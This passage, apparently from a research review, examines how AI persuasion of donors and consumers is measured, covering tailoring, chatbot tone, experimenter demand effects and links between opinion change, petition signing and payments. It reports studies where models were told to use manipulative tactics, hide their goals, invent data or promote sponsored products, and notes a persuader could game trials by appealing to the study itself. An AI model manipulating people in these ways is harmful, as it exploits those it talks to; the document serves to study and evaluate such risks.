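Caffier and colleagues compared GPT-4.5 with human writers and also varied how well each appeal suited its reader. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity, and showed each participant generic posts, posts written for their own group and posts written for a very different group. An older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for young, secular, left-leaning women. The matched and mismatched posts came from the same kind of writer with the same instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of tailoring a post to its reader.

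In the first experiment, matched posts raised no more than generic ones, and mismatched posts did worse. In the second, matched posts drew 13.7% of the $0.10 bonus, against 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The 2.6-point gain of matched over generic posts was about as large as GPT-4.5's 2.8-point lead over the human writers.

Caffier and colleagues suggest that matching worked better the second time because the human writers, who were ordinary Americans, wrote for people like themselves. The researchers reused the AI posts from the first experiment, so this can't be the whole explanation if those posts also benefited. They found no evidence that the benefit of matching differed between human and AI posts. The first experiment may also have missed a small effect of matching by chance.

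The researchers told both human writers and GPT-4.5 to include a clear call to action, and suggested emotional language and relatable values. GPT-4.5's posts used longer words, a more positive tone and more moral language than the human ones. Any of these differences might explain its lead, but the researchers didn't vary them separately.

A second set of experiments found a much larger effect of wording. Chicago Booth's *Who’s asking?* describes three studies by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues, who varied whether an appeal used the first person ("I lost my home") or the third ("She lost her home"), and whether it came from a human or an AI fundraiser. In the first study, 345 people received 100 tokens, which the researchers later converted into money, and could give any number to a sick girl. They gave these averages:

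| Fundraiser | First person | Third person | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 69.8 | 44.8 | 57.3 |
| Human | 50.2 | 74.7 | 62.5 |

AI fundraisers beat humans by about 20 tokens when the appeals were in the first person, but lost by about 30 when they were in the third person. Averaged over both wordings, the gap is only 5 tokens, so which of the two seems more persuasive here depends almost entirely on the wording the researcher chooses to test.

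These effects need independent replication. A change of 25 tokens is about one standard deviation, several times the usual effect of changing a request, and it went against Talhelm's prediction. The pattern also disappeared in the third study when the appeal described an anonymous group instead of a named person. By contrast, in a much smaller experiment, *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024), the 76 participants were no more willing to donate to a chatbot with human features, and a name and a personal story made their attitudes to it worse.

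A third experiment varied the chatbot's tone. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, which was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The researchers told the pessimistic versions never to mention hope and to dwell on loss and death. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

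People trusted the pessimistic versions less and thought them less competent, yet tended to give them more. The evidence for larger gifts is weak (p = 0.05). Because the researchers tested three traits, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one result that strong even if none of the traits had any effect. Gifts did not differ significantly across the eight versions as a whole. An earlier experiment by the same group had favoured optimism, and the reviews of gain and loss wording found no effect, so it is too early to conclude that pessimistic wording increases giving.

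Among individuals, each extra point of trust in the chatbot went with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and competence by 0.37. If those ratings had caused the donations, pessimism should have reduced giving by about €0.55 per person, but donations went up if anything. Perhaps people who already wanted to give also rated the chatbot more favorably. Ranking these versions by how trustworthy they seemed might have put them in the wrong order for raising money.

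Genç and colleagues also had a separate group of 193 people identify the intended style. The group identified optimism or pessimism correctly 89% of the time, but authority or submissiveness only 59%. Telling a model to use a style therefore does not guarantee that the target will notice it.

### Separating the model from the wording

In the donation experiment, the AI system had instructions to focus on what a gift achieves, which is on Saeri and colleagues' list of the best-supported methods. In research reported by Stanford's business school, numbers about a charity's impact nearly quadrupled the donation rate compared with no information. Some of the AI system's 21.3p may therefore be due to the researchers' choice of strategy. A typical change of wording has too small an effect to explain all of it, but the most effective changes might explain a large part.

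Finding the right words is arguably what persuasion is, so finding a good line counts as persuasive skill in a model, as it does in a fundraiser. But if a model's advantage consists of one sentence, anybody can paste that sentence into a weaker model's prompt, or print it on a leaflet, and get much the same result. Restricting access to the stronger model would then achieve little.

An experiment can measure these parts separately by having every model use every frame. It also needs a neutral chat, a request with no argument, and the best fixed message the researchers can find. They should choose that message using one group of people and measure its effect on another, because the message that does best in a pilot usually does so partly by luck.

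Suppose the average gifts from a £1 bonus came out like this (the figures are invented):

| Condition | No model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 20p | – | – |
| Plain request | 24p | – | – |
| Best fixed message | 33p | – | – |
| Model must use facts about impact | – | 36p | 35p |
| Model must tell one child's story | – | 30p | 29p |
| Model chooses its own approach | – | 36p | 30p |

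Model A's treatment effect when it chooses freely is 16p. It splits into three parts:

16p = 4p (asking) + 9p (the fixed message) + 3p (what Model A adds)

Anyone who has the message can get more than half of the score. Real data can show a similar pattern. In the Against Malaria Foundation experiment, the fixed message had most of the effect that the conversation had.

A trial that ran only the condition in the last row would also make Model A look much more persuasive than Model B, since it raised 6p more. But when both models use the same frame, the amounts they raise differ by only a penny. If the transcripts show that Model A usually chose facts and Model B usually chose the story, then nearly all of the gap comes from that choice. An extra line in the prompt telling Model B to use facts would make it almost as effective, and almost as dangerous, as Model A.

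Choosing well could still be a real skill if Model A can do it again when the circumstances change. The researchers should repeat the test with causes and requests that don't suit the wording it usually uses. Facts about lives saved per pound are little help to a local theatre, and "even a penny will help" makes no sense from someone who needs a £500 deposit. A model that switches to a better approach and keeps its lead has shown a more general skill than repeating a memorised line. Honesty rules should stay the same throughout, because a model that may invent its facts can make almost any frame fit. Genç and colleagues, for example, told every version of their chatbot to make up realistic data and stories.

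Crossed designs need many participants. If gifts have a standard deviation of 35p, a study needs about 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5p gap between two models, and about 6,100 for the same chance of detecting a 5p change in that gap from one frame to another. Testing short written appeals takes fewer participants because each person can judge several, as in Caffier and colleagues' experiments. However, readers who see six appeals side by side may compare them in a way that donors normally wouldn't.

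## Whether participants give to please the researcher

A participant who reads about Save the Children for ten minutes and then gets the chance to donate can easily guess that the researchers are studying generosity. She may give 30p to help them get the result they want, or because she doesn't want them to think she is mean. In both cases, the researchers would attribute her donation to the persuader.

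The psychologist Martin Orne thought in 1962 that people in experiments try to be "good subjects". In his view, they use the recruitment notice, the instructions and the researcher's manner to work out what the researcher hopes to find, then act to confirm it. The economist Daniel Zizzo noted in 2010 that such demand effects can also arise when participants feel social pressure from the experimenter.

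Participants who give because they have guessed the hypothesis will stop if the researchers disguise it. Others feel pressure to give because the researchers can see their choices, whatever they think the study is testing. A cover story won't change their behaviour, but privacy might. Bardsley found that participants in dictator games became much less generous once they could also take money, and thought that giving in these games was more likely an artefact of the experiment than a sign of concern for others.

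### Gifts the researcher cannot see

Most dictator games hide the players' identities from each other but not from the researcher. Hoffman and colleagues (1994) ran a "double-blind" version in which even the researchers could not tell who had given what, and people gave much less. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, put the fall at around 42% or a little more. Other double-blind experiments found smaller falls, and Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2012) found little effect.

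Privacy may not have caused the large fall. The economist George Loewenstein suggested in 1999 that Hoffman's procedure could have created a demand effect of its own. A researcher who goes to great lengths to hide people's choices may seem to expect them to keep the money.

In an online trial, the researchers normally know how much each person gave because they have to pay out the rest of the bonus. They could come closer to a double-blind design by having a payment firm record each decision and give them only the average for each batch of 20 people. Participants might still feel awkward about refusing the persuader.

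The awkwardness of saying no to a persuader should count as part of the measured effect, because a fundraiser who makes people uncomfortable about refusing has the same effect outside a study. Only the wish to please the researcher is a source of error. De Quidt and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on pay, where a wish to please the employer may be part of what the researcher wants to measure.

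Dadic and colleagues (2025), in *Donations in the digital age*, registered a trial that tests the effect of an audience separately from that of argument. Participants earn money by counting zeros, then report how much they want to give through a web form, to a chatbot or to a person in a live chat. The steps are the same in each case, and the chatbot and the person only answer questions and record the gift. The researchers expect people to give more through the chatbot than through the form. If they do, some of what looks like AI persuasion could come from having an audience, even an artificial one.

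### Pushing people on purpose

Researchers can never be sure that they have hidden every cue. De Quidt and colleagues therefore did the opposite and told people outright what they expected, to see how far this would move them. The method has three steps:

1. Add a sentence to the instructions of some participants, telling them that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to give more than they normally would.
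2. Tell other participants that the researchers expect them to give less.
3. Use the average gifts of the two groups as upper and lower bounds on what people would give if they had no wish to please the researchers.

Let a be that natural average gift, a⁻ the average among people with the cue to give less, and a⁺ the average among people with the cue to give more. The assumption is

a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

The assumption holds if people on average go along with what the researchers want, and if they learn at least as much about those wishes from the explicit sentence as from the study's hidden cues. Nobody can observe a, so nobody can test the whole assumption directly, but the first condition seems safe. When people made the same decision twice, the second time with a strongly worded cue, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the opposite way.

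The strongly worded version was "You will do us a favor if you give more", or less. In dictator games on Mechanical Turk with about $1 at stake, people gave these shares to another participant:

| Wording | Cue to give less | No cue | Cue to give more | Gap between cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ("we expect") | 31.8% | 31.3% | 38.2% | 6.3 points |
| Strong ("do us a favor") | 25.1% | 28.2% | 43.4% | 18.3 points |

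These are large effects for one sentence. The weak cue to give more added about 7 points, roughly what the canvassers in the donation experiment added in ten minutes of conversation, although the recipients and participants were different. Cues to give less had little or no effect. This asymmetry is a problem for persuasion trials, where the hidden cue nearly always encourages giving more.

The dictator game was also among the more responsive to cues about what the researcher wanted, out of the eleven tasks that de Quidt and colleagues tested. The average gap across all eleven was 0.13 standard deviations with the weak wording and about 0.6 with the strong. People responded to the cues about equally whether their choices involved real money or were hypothetical, though real money might reduce the response at higher stakes.

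### Evidence that participants don't help much

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) are less worried. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis. One experiment tested whether people would be more willing to allow a white supremacist rally after reading about the group's right to free speech. Knowing the hypothesis did not make the treatment effects larger. Even a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis increased the effects only some of the time on Mechanical Turk, and not at all in a commercial survey panel.

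This is consistent with the dictator-game figures. De Quidt and colleagues measured changes in the average gift, while Mummolo and Peterson measured changes in the difference between treatment and control. A cue that raises giving by 5p in both groups changes the average but not the difference.

Inattention may also explain why the cues did so little. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants couldn't pick out the hypothesis a few minutes after reading it. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) treats this as a problem with online surveys rather than as reassurance. In de Quidt and colleagues' representative American panel, people who passed an attention test responded more strongly to the cues. Inattention protects AI trials less, because participants have to read and answer messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed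 an engagement check.

Newer evidence on giving is mostly reassuring. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran a dictator game on Prolific, which also supplied the donation experiment's participants, and told some players the hypothesis. This changed what people believed about the study but had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

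Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, used the strong wording to try to distort their own results, asking for higher choices in one condition and lower choices in the other. In one task, 236 American students decided how much of $20 to give to a food bank, with and without a matching donation. The food bank still received significantly more with the match, which is weak reassurance because the match doubled every gift automatically. The students' own gifts averaged about $8.80 with or without the match. Opposing cues could push the gap between those gifts to $1.31 in one direction or $1.86 in the other, about 7% and 9% of the $20. With fewer than 80 students per group, chance could account for gaps of that size.

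Across all eight decisions in that study, strong cues shifted the choices of people on Prolific by an average of about 0.10 standard deviations in each direction. If gifts from a £1 bonus have a standard deviation of 35p, that is 3.5p either way, much less than in the older dictator games. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a recent review, concludes that good design normally solves the problem and that its likely impact is limited. That seems right for most experiments, but the ones described here had no persuader, and adding one changes the problem.

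### When the request is also a cue

The request for money is what an AI trial sets out to test, and it also tells participants what the study is about. Let D be the extra amount that people give to please the researchers. Then

measured effect = true effect + D(persuasion) − D(control)

In the donation experiment, every group answered questions about the charity before the chat. These questions hinted at the purpose of the study, but the comparison with the control group removes their effect because both sides saw them. Only the persuasion groups then spent ten minutes on the case for donating. If this raised D from 5p to 9p, 4p of the measured effect would come from participants trying to please the researchers. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the treatment itself provides the extra hint.

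Bounds can show how much this might matter. For a treatment effect, the lower bound compares persuaded people with a cue to give less and control participants with a cue to give more. The upper bound does the reverse:

lower bound = a⁻(persuasion) − a⁺(control)

upper bound = a⁺(persuasion) − a⁻(control)

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run these extra groups, but the dictator-game figures give a rough idea of the result. If both groups responded to cues as those dictators did, the bounds would equal the measured effect plus or minus the gap in the table. The AI system's effect of 21.3p would lie between 15p and 28p with the weak wording and between 3p and 40p with the strong. The canvassers' 6.6p would lie between 0p and 13p, or between −12p and 25p. So the AI system very probably raised some money by persuasion, while the canvassers' smaller effect is much easier to explain away. (These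 ranges leave out chance variation.)

The weak wording may be too weak for a trial of persuasion. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, participants combine the hidden cue and the explicit sentence into a belief that runs from −1 (the researchers want low gifts) to +1 (they want high gifts). If the cues disagree, the belief is

(p − q) / (1 − pq)

where p is the probability that participants attach to the hidden cue being informative, and q is the same for the sentence. Suppose ten minutes of appeals give p = 0.6 and one sentence about expecting less gives q = 0.4. The belief is then about +0.26. People still think that the researchers want high gifts, so the supposed lower bound is too high. The strong wording is safer in the persuasion group for this reason, even though it produces wider bounds.

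### Comparing two persuaders

Comparing two persuaders avoids much of this problem. If an AI system and a canvasser both spend ten minutes asking for money for the same charity, participants in both groups have similar reasons to think the researchers want them to give. Whatever they give to please the researchers then largely cancels out when the two groups' donations are compared.

Here is an illustrative trial with invented average gifts from a £1 bonus:

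| Group | Cue to give less | No cue | Cue to give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 27p | 30p | 34p |
| Canvasser | 33p | 37p | 41p |
| AI system | 44p | 50p | 52p |

The AI system's measured effect is 20p (50p − 30p), with bounds of 10p (44p − 34p) and 25p (52p − 27p). Because the lower bound is above zero, participants' wish to please the researcher can't explain the whole effect. The canvassers' measured effect is 7p, with bounds of −1p and 14p, so a wish to please could explain all of it.

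The AI system leads the canvassers by 13p, with bounds of 3p and 19p. These bounds are no narrower than the others because they allow for cues that push the two groups in opposite directions, which is unlikely when both persuaders are asking for the same thing. If the researchers give both groups the same cue, the lead is 11p whether they ask for more (52p − 41p) or less (44p − 33p). In the model, a cue that agrees with what both groups already suspect always brings their beliefs closer together, so a trial of two fundraisers should use the cue to give more.

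Researchers can have each participant make the donation decision once without a cue and again at the end with one, instead of recruiting nine separate groups. De Quidt and colleagues found similar gaps with repeated decisions and with separate groups.

The comparison still fails if one persuader gives a stronger cue than the other. An AI system that writes longer messages may repeat the request more often. It may also get people to agree to small steps during the chat, and someone who has said "yes, I'd like to help" may feel that the researchers will notice if she gives nothing. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI system 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on such escalating commitment, although these ratings don't reliably show what a persuader did.

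A persuader could also appeal to the study itself, for example by pointing out that the bonus is the researchers' money or that a gift would help their project. These appeals could raise a lot of money in a trial but none outside it. Evaluators can search the transcripts for them or forbid them in the prompt.

Participants' guesses about whether the persuader is an AI can also affect how much they give. Someone who thinks they are talking to an AI may decide that the study is about whether AI can persuade people, and then cooperate or resist on principle. Hackenburg and colleagues reduced this risk by not telling participants whether their partner was human, but some participants may have guessed correctly.

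Small differences between cues are most misleading when the persuaders are about equally good. In Winichakul and colleagues' larger online samples, opposing cues produced a statistically significant effect where there was probably none. Likewise, in a trial with thousands of participants, one of two equally persuasive models could rank clearly above the other because it mentioned the bonus more often.

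### Does an effect that lasts have to be sincere?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This helps address the concern in their attitude studies, where the AI systems' effect was 12.9 points on the day and still 1.9 points a median of ten months later. A participant who exaggerated her agreement to be helpful had little reason to do so again months later. She might have remembered the chat and tried to help again because the same researchers were asking the same questions, but this seems unlikely to explain much after so long.

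However, persistence is evidence of a real change of mind only for the part of the effect that lasted, about a seventh of the original. The other 11 points could have been compliance, or real changes of mind that wore off.

The argument doesn't support the donation result, because neither persuader had a detectable effect on the new decision months later. The original gifts may still have been sincere. The follow-up measured whether people would give again without another conversation, and a sincere donor might feel she had already done her share. The control group was also small (341 people at the start), which makes a modest lasting effect hard to detect.

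The charity or the fraudster keeps the money even if the effect on the giver doesn't last. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only lasting persuasion matters, but it doesn't answer the worry about demand effects. If people gave to please the researchers, they would not have given in a setting without researchers, and the charity or the fraudster would have received nothing.

A better test would have a separate team give the same people a chance to donate a day or two after the chat, rather than months later, in what looks like an unrelated survey. The effect would have had little time to fade, and participants would have less reason to connect the decision with the researchers who arranged the chat.

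### Lying about where the money goes

Some persuasion experiments have used fictitious non-profits. Telling people that their money will go to a charity when it won't is a lie, and is more serious than not telling them that two surveys are linked. Mummolo and Peterson's results weaken one common excuse for deception, that researchers must mislead participants to stop them from confirming the hypothesis.

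Deception can also damage later studies. Many people on survey sites take part in one study after another, and those who learn that a charity was invented may doubt that the next one is real. Suppose a persuader's facts about what a gift achieves add 20p to the average gift from people who trust the researchers, but nothing to gifts from the quarter of participants who think the researchers will keep the money. The average effect falls to 15p. A persuader who first convinces the doubters that the charity will receive the money might recover some of the missing 5p, so the score would partly measure skill at repairing distrust that earlier researchers had caused.

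The remaining gifts also become harder to interpret. Someone who gives 20p despite doubting that the money will reach any children is more likely to be giving for the sake of appearances.

The bounds also work only if participants believe the sentence about what the researchers expect. De Quidt and colleagues point out that people who are used to second-guessing researchers may ignore it. The gap in giving between the two cues would then be close to zero, which would look like proof that nobody was trying to please the researchers.

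Proof of payment is an easy way to protect participants' trust. Dadic and colleagues' design lets participants ask for confirmation of their donation, and other trials could do the same or publish the charity's receipt. Researchers who want to test an invented cause can tell participants that it is invented and that the money will go to a real charity with a similar purpose.

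## Whether success with money goes with other kinds of influence

If monetary transfer tasks measure a general ability to persuade, persuaders should rank similarly on other tests of persuasion. In studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems beat professional canvassers at both changing attitudes and raising donations. But with only two kinds of persuader, two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking half the time by chance. A better test would compare many models or methods on several outcomes.

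### Signatures, opinions and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* comes closest to this. British adults rated their support for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, pig farming or child poverty, and then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. For most of them, the model had been told to get them to sign without revealing that aim, while about a fifth had a neutral chat about something else. Afterwards they could sign the petition with their name and email address. The researchers counted only people who completed the whole process, not those who only told the chatbot they would sign.

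The first experiment had 8,000 participants and the second had 9,950. Some people took part in both. The table shows the effect of a persuasive chat compared with a neutral one.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | – |
| Chose the petition's organisation over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
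| Clicks to earn money for the organisation (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | – |

Each click earned the organisation 3p, so the extra effort was worth about 7p. The effect is no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded.

The persuasive chats raised all four outcomes more than the neutral ones did, but this doesn't establish a general ability to persuade, since a good leaflet might also have raised all four. One outcome can also affect another. For example, someone who has just signed a petition may donate to be consistent. It would be more useful to know whether the chats that had the largest effect on one outcome also had the largest effects on the others.

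The researchers checked this for opinions and signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, made by crossing five models with three kinds of prompt. The second compared eight strategies:

- stirring empathy and outrage
- helping the person make a specific plan to act
- describing the person as someone who acts on their values
- asking for small commitments that gradually grow
- getting the person to imagine regretting not acting
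- giving facts about the issue
- giving facts about what one person's action achieves
- letting the model choose from all of these

The correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions and 0.18 across the eight strategies, so the conditions that increased support the most were not the ones that increased signing the most.

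Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Free choice of strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points, followed by specific plans at 21.2 and growing commitments at 20.6. How much people said they had learned correlated closely with the effect on opinions (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

The correlations concern signatures, so they don't show that success in raising money is also separate from success in changing opinions. The paper doesn't report the donation effect for each of the 15 conditions. The models also had instructions to win signatures, so any donations were a by-product and may not reflect how well a model could raise money.

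### How chance can hide a correlation

Both correlations are based on very few data points. The correlation of 0.05, from 15 points, has a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55, and the correlation of 0.18, from eight points, has one of about −0.60 to 0.79. The results are consistent with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one.

Random error also tends to pull a correlation towards zero. Each condition's effect is an estimate from a limited number of people, and noisy estimates may not line up even if the true effects do. The standard formula for this, known as attenuation, is

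observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates. Reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that is real:

R = true variance ÷ (true variance + variance due to chance)

It is low when each condition has few participants. It is also low when the conditions are about equally effective, because there is then little real variation between them.

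The published results allow a rough estimate for the second experiment. The researchers' test for differences in signing between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.42. If the strategies had been equally effective, the expected value would have been 7. Chance therefore accounts for roughly 7 ÷ 22.42, or 31%, of the variation, and the reliability is about 0.69. The strategies differed much more in their effects on opinions, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, so suppose that the reliability there was 0.9. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as

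0.8 × √(0.69 × 0.9) = 0.63

With only eight points, a correlation has to reach 0.71 to be statistically significant. The researchers would probably have missed even a strong relationship.

The first experiment had more conditions but only about 430 people in each, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points on each signing rate. The correlation of 0.87 between learning and opinions suggests that the opinion effects had a reliability of at least 0.76, which is 0.87 squared. The rest depends on how much the conditions really differed:

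| Real spread in signing effects (standard deviation) | Reliability of signing effects | How a true correlation of 0.8 would appear |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 points, as estimated for the second experiment | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 point | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Neither figure reaches the 0.51 needed for significance with 15 points.

Noise is probably not the whole explanation, though. The formula assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but here both measures came from the same people. If a condition happened to have more agreeable participants, it would look better on both opinions and signing, which would push the correlation up.

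Facts about the issue led to about four fewer signatures per 100 people than the other strategies. This result is also hard to dismiss, because the researchers had planned the comparison before the second experiment and the difference was roughly two and a half times its standard error. Facts are very likely better at changing opinions than at getting signatures. It remains unclear whether persuasive power over opinions is unrelated to persuasive power over actions in general.

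The data are public, so researchers could calculate the 15 donation effects and compare them with the signing effects. The comparison would be worth making but might be inconclusive. If gifts have a standard deviation of 35 points of the bonus, each donation effect would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with an average effect of 4.9. If the real differences between conditions had a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability would be about 0.26, and the ranking of fundraisers would mostly reflect chance.

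### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but changed behaviour mainly among those who did. Supporters had little room to agree more, but the researchers found that this didn't explain the pattern.

Political scientists distinguish persuading people from mobilising them, which means finding people who already agree and getting them to act. Because of this difference, the same persuaders could rank differently on a test of opinions and a test of donations. In an invented example, Ann and Bob each talk to 100 supporters and 100 opponents of a charity. Ann wins over 20 opponents, of whom two donate. Bob wins over nobody but gets 15 supporters to donate who would otherwise have kept their money. Ann is far ahead of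 Bob on opinions but far behind him on donations. If both spoke only to opponents, Ann would be ahead on both tests.

The choice of cause affects what a money task measures. Few people object to Save the Children, so a persuader raising money for it mostly needs to get people to act. A stranger who asks for money for himself has no existing supporters, so he must first convince people that he deserves it.

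AI systems can also convert opponents. In the attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different kinds of human persuader. The AI systems' lead was largest among people who were least sympathetic at the start. Nobody has reported the same breakdown for the donation experiment, so it isn't clear whether the AI system won there by converting sceptics or by getting larger donations from people who already liked the charity.

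### Donating, investing and buying

In a Google DeepMind study using the model Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues asked people in Britain, the United States and India for money in three different situations. A third of the 10,101 participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third chatted with a model that had the same goal but was told not to deceive. The rest turned over cards with short written arguments for one side. Everyone then had two chances to act, one of which involved money.

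- In public policy, participants could sign a petition and give part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small real bonus on their own plan, which might double it or halve it.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred.

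(The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented.) The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's appendix.

| Action | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: sign petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Policy: donate | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Finance: see an adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Finance: stake the bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
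| Health: see an adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Health: pay for a trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The AI system did significantly better than the cards at winning signatures and at getting people to stake their bonus. It did not do significantly better at raising donations or at prompting either action in health. On a quick reading, this suggests that AI can get people to sign things but not to pay for them.

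The model told not to deceive had an odds ratio of 1.25 for both petitions and donations, so the results don't show that it influenced signing more than donating. The odds ratio is the odds of an action in an AI group divided by the odds in the card group, where the odds are the number of people who took the action divided by the number who didn't. Only the effect on petitions was significant, because many more people signed than donated, which made that estimate more precise (1.06 to 1.48 for petitions, 0.98 to 1.58 for donations).

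Combining the two AI groups gives a more precise estimate. Of their 2,385 members, 14.6% donated, 2.6 percentage points more than in the card group (95% interval about 0.2 to 4.9 points). This calculation is post hoc and does not correct for the number of tests in the study, so it is only suggestive. Still, the AI system probably raised donations a little.

Some of that increase follows from how the researchers defined success. They offered participants a campaign group that matched their final opinion, but counted a donation as a success only if the group was also on the side the persuader had argued for. Changing someone's mind therefore made a successful donation possible, even if the person was no more generous than before.

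The appendix allows a rough estimate of how much changed opinions contributed. If everyone who started on the persuader's side stayed there, about 69% of the card group and 77% of the AI groups finished on that side. If people on that side had been equally likely to donate in every group, donations would have risen from 12.1% to about 13.5%. On these assumptions, changed opinions could account for a little over half of the 2.6 points.

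People also make the three payments for different reasons. Someone who donates supports a cause and gets nothing back. Someone who pays for a supplement wants the product. Someone who stakes a bonus hopes to make money and has to be confident in their own plan. The staking measure counts anyone who stakes money, whichever fund their plan favours, so a person who rejected the AI system's advice and bet on the other fund would count as a success. A model could be good at boosting people's confidence but unable to make them more generous.

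### Different rivals for the AI system

Across the three subjects, the effects on money and on beliefs do seem to go together. The table gives odds ratios for the model told to manipulate:

| Subject | Changed sides | Committed money |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 3.44 | 1.52 |
| Policy | 2.10 | 1.25 |
| Health | 1.42 | 1.16 |

Both columns rank the three subjects in the same order, but this would happen by chance one time in six. Differences in the cards could also produce the same order. In health, the cards showed short reviews that supposedly came from a focus group, and 46% of people who had preferred the other supplement switched after reading them. In finance and policy, 35% and 32% switched. The finance cards also strengthened the existing preferences of only 17% of people, compared with 58% in health. A strong set of cards makes the AI system look weak by comparison on every outcome,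 so the outcomes agree for reasons unrelated to the model.

For the same reason, these results aren't comparable with effects measured against a neutral chat. A persuader who raises donations by 2.6 points more than a set of arguments for the same side may raise them by much more than that when compared with a neutral chat.

The two AI groups provide a cleaner comparison, since they differ only in the model's instructions. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other, but donations were almost identical. In health, the model told to manipulate changed the preferences of 55% of the people who had started on the opposite side, compared with 41% for the other model. Payments for a trial differed by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance. A method can therefore be clearly better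 at changing preferences without bringing in noticeably more money.

### A book or a dollar

A shopping experiment shows a much larger gap between choosing something and paying for it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in several ways.

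When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was told to persuade. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered it only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take $1. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The persuasive chatbot had raised the choice of sponsored books by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search page, but the share of people who kept their book was only 4.6 points higher. A rough interval for this difference is −2 to 11 points, so a modest increase is possible.

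Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot created real conviction, because people who had merely gone along with it would have taken the cash. This is a fair point, but most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so the decision may have depended mainly on how much each person wanted any e-book. Some of the conviction was also fragile. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by only about one point in the search group.

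As in the petition experiments, the models had no instructions to affect the money decision. They were told to get people to choose certain books, not to make people value a book more than cash. The null result therefore doesn't show that they would fail to affect that decision if told to.

The tactics that went with success in this experiment might not help a fundraiser either. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot added doubts and caveats about the other books or described them flatly. Someone deciding whether to donate a bonus is choosing between giving the money and keeping it, so the chatbot has no rival product to criticize, and most people already know what the money is worth to them.

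Salvi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them. They conclude that this kind of persuasion is a property of current models as a class. But each version of the experiment had only about 80 people per model. With samples that small, one model could make 10 more sales per 100 people than another without the difference being significant.

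### Advice that costs the target money

A persuader in a paid quiz can reduce people's earnings without asking them for money. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some people worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. The human persuaders earned more when they succeeded.

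| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

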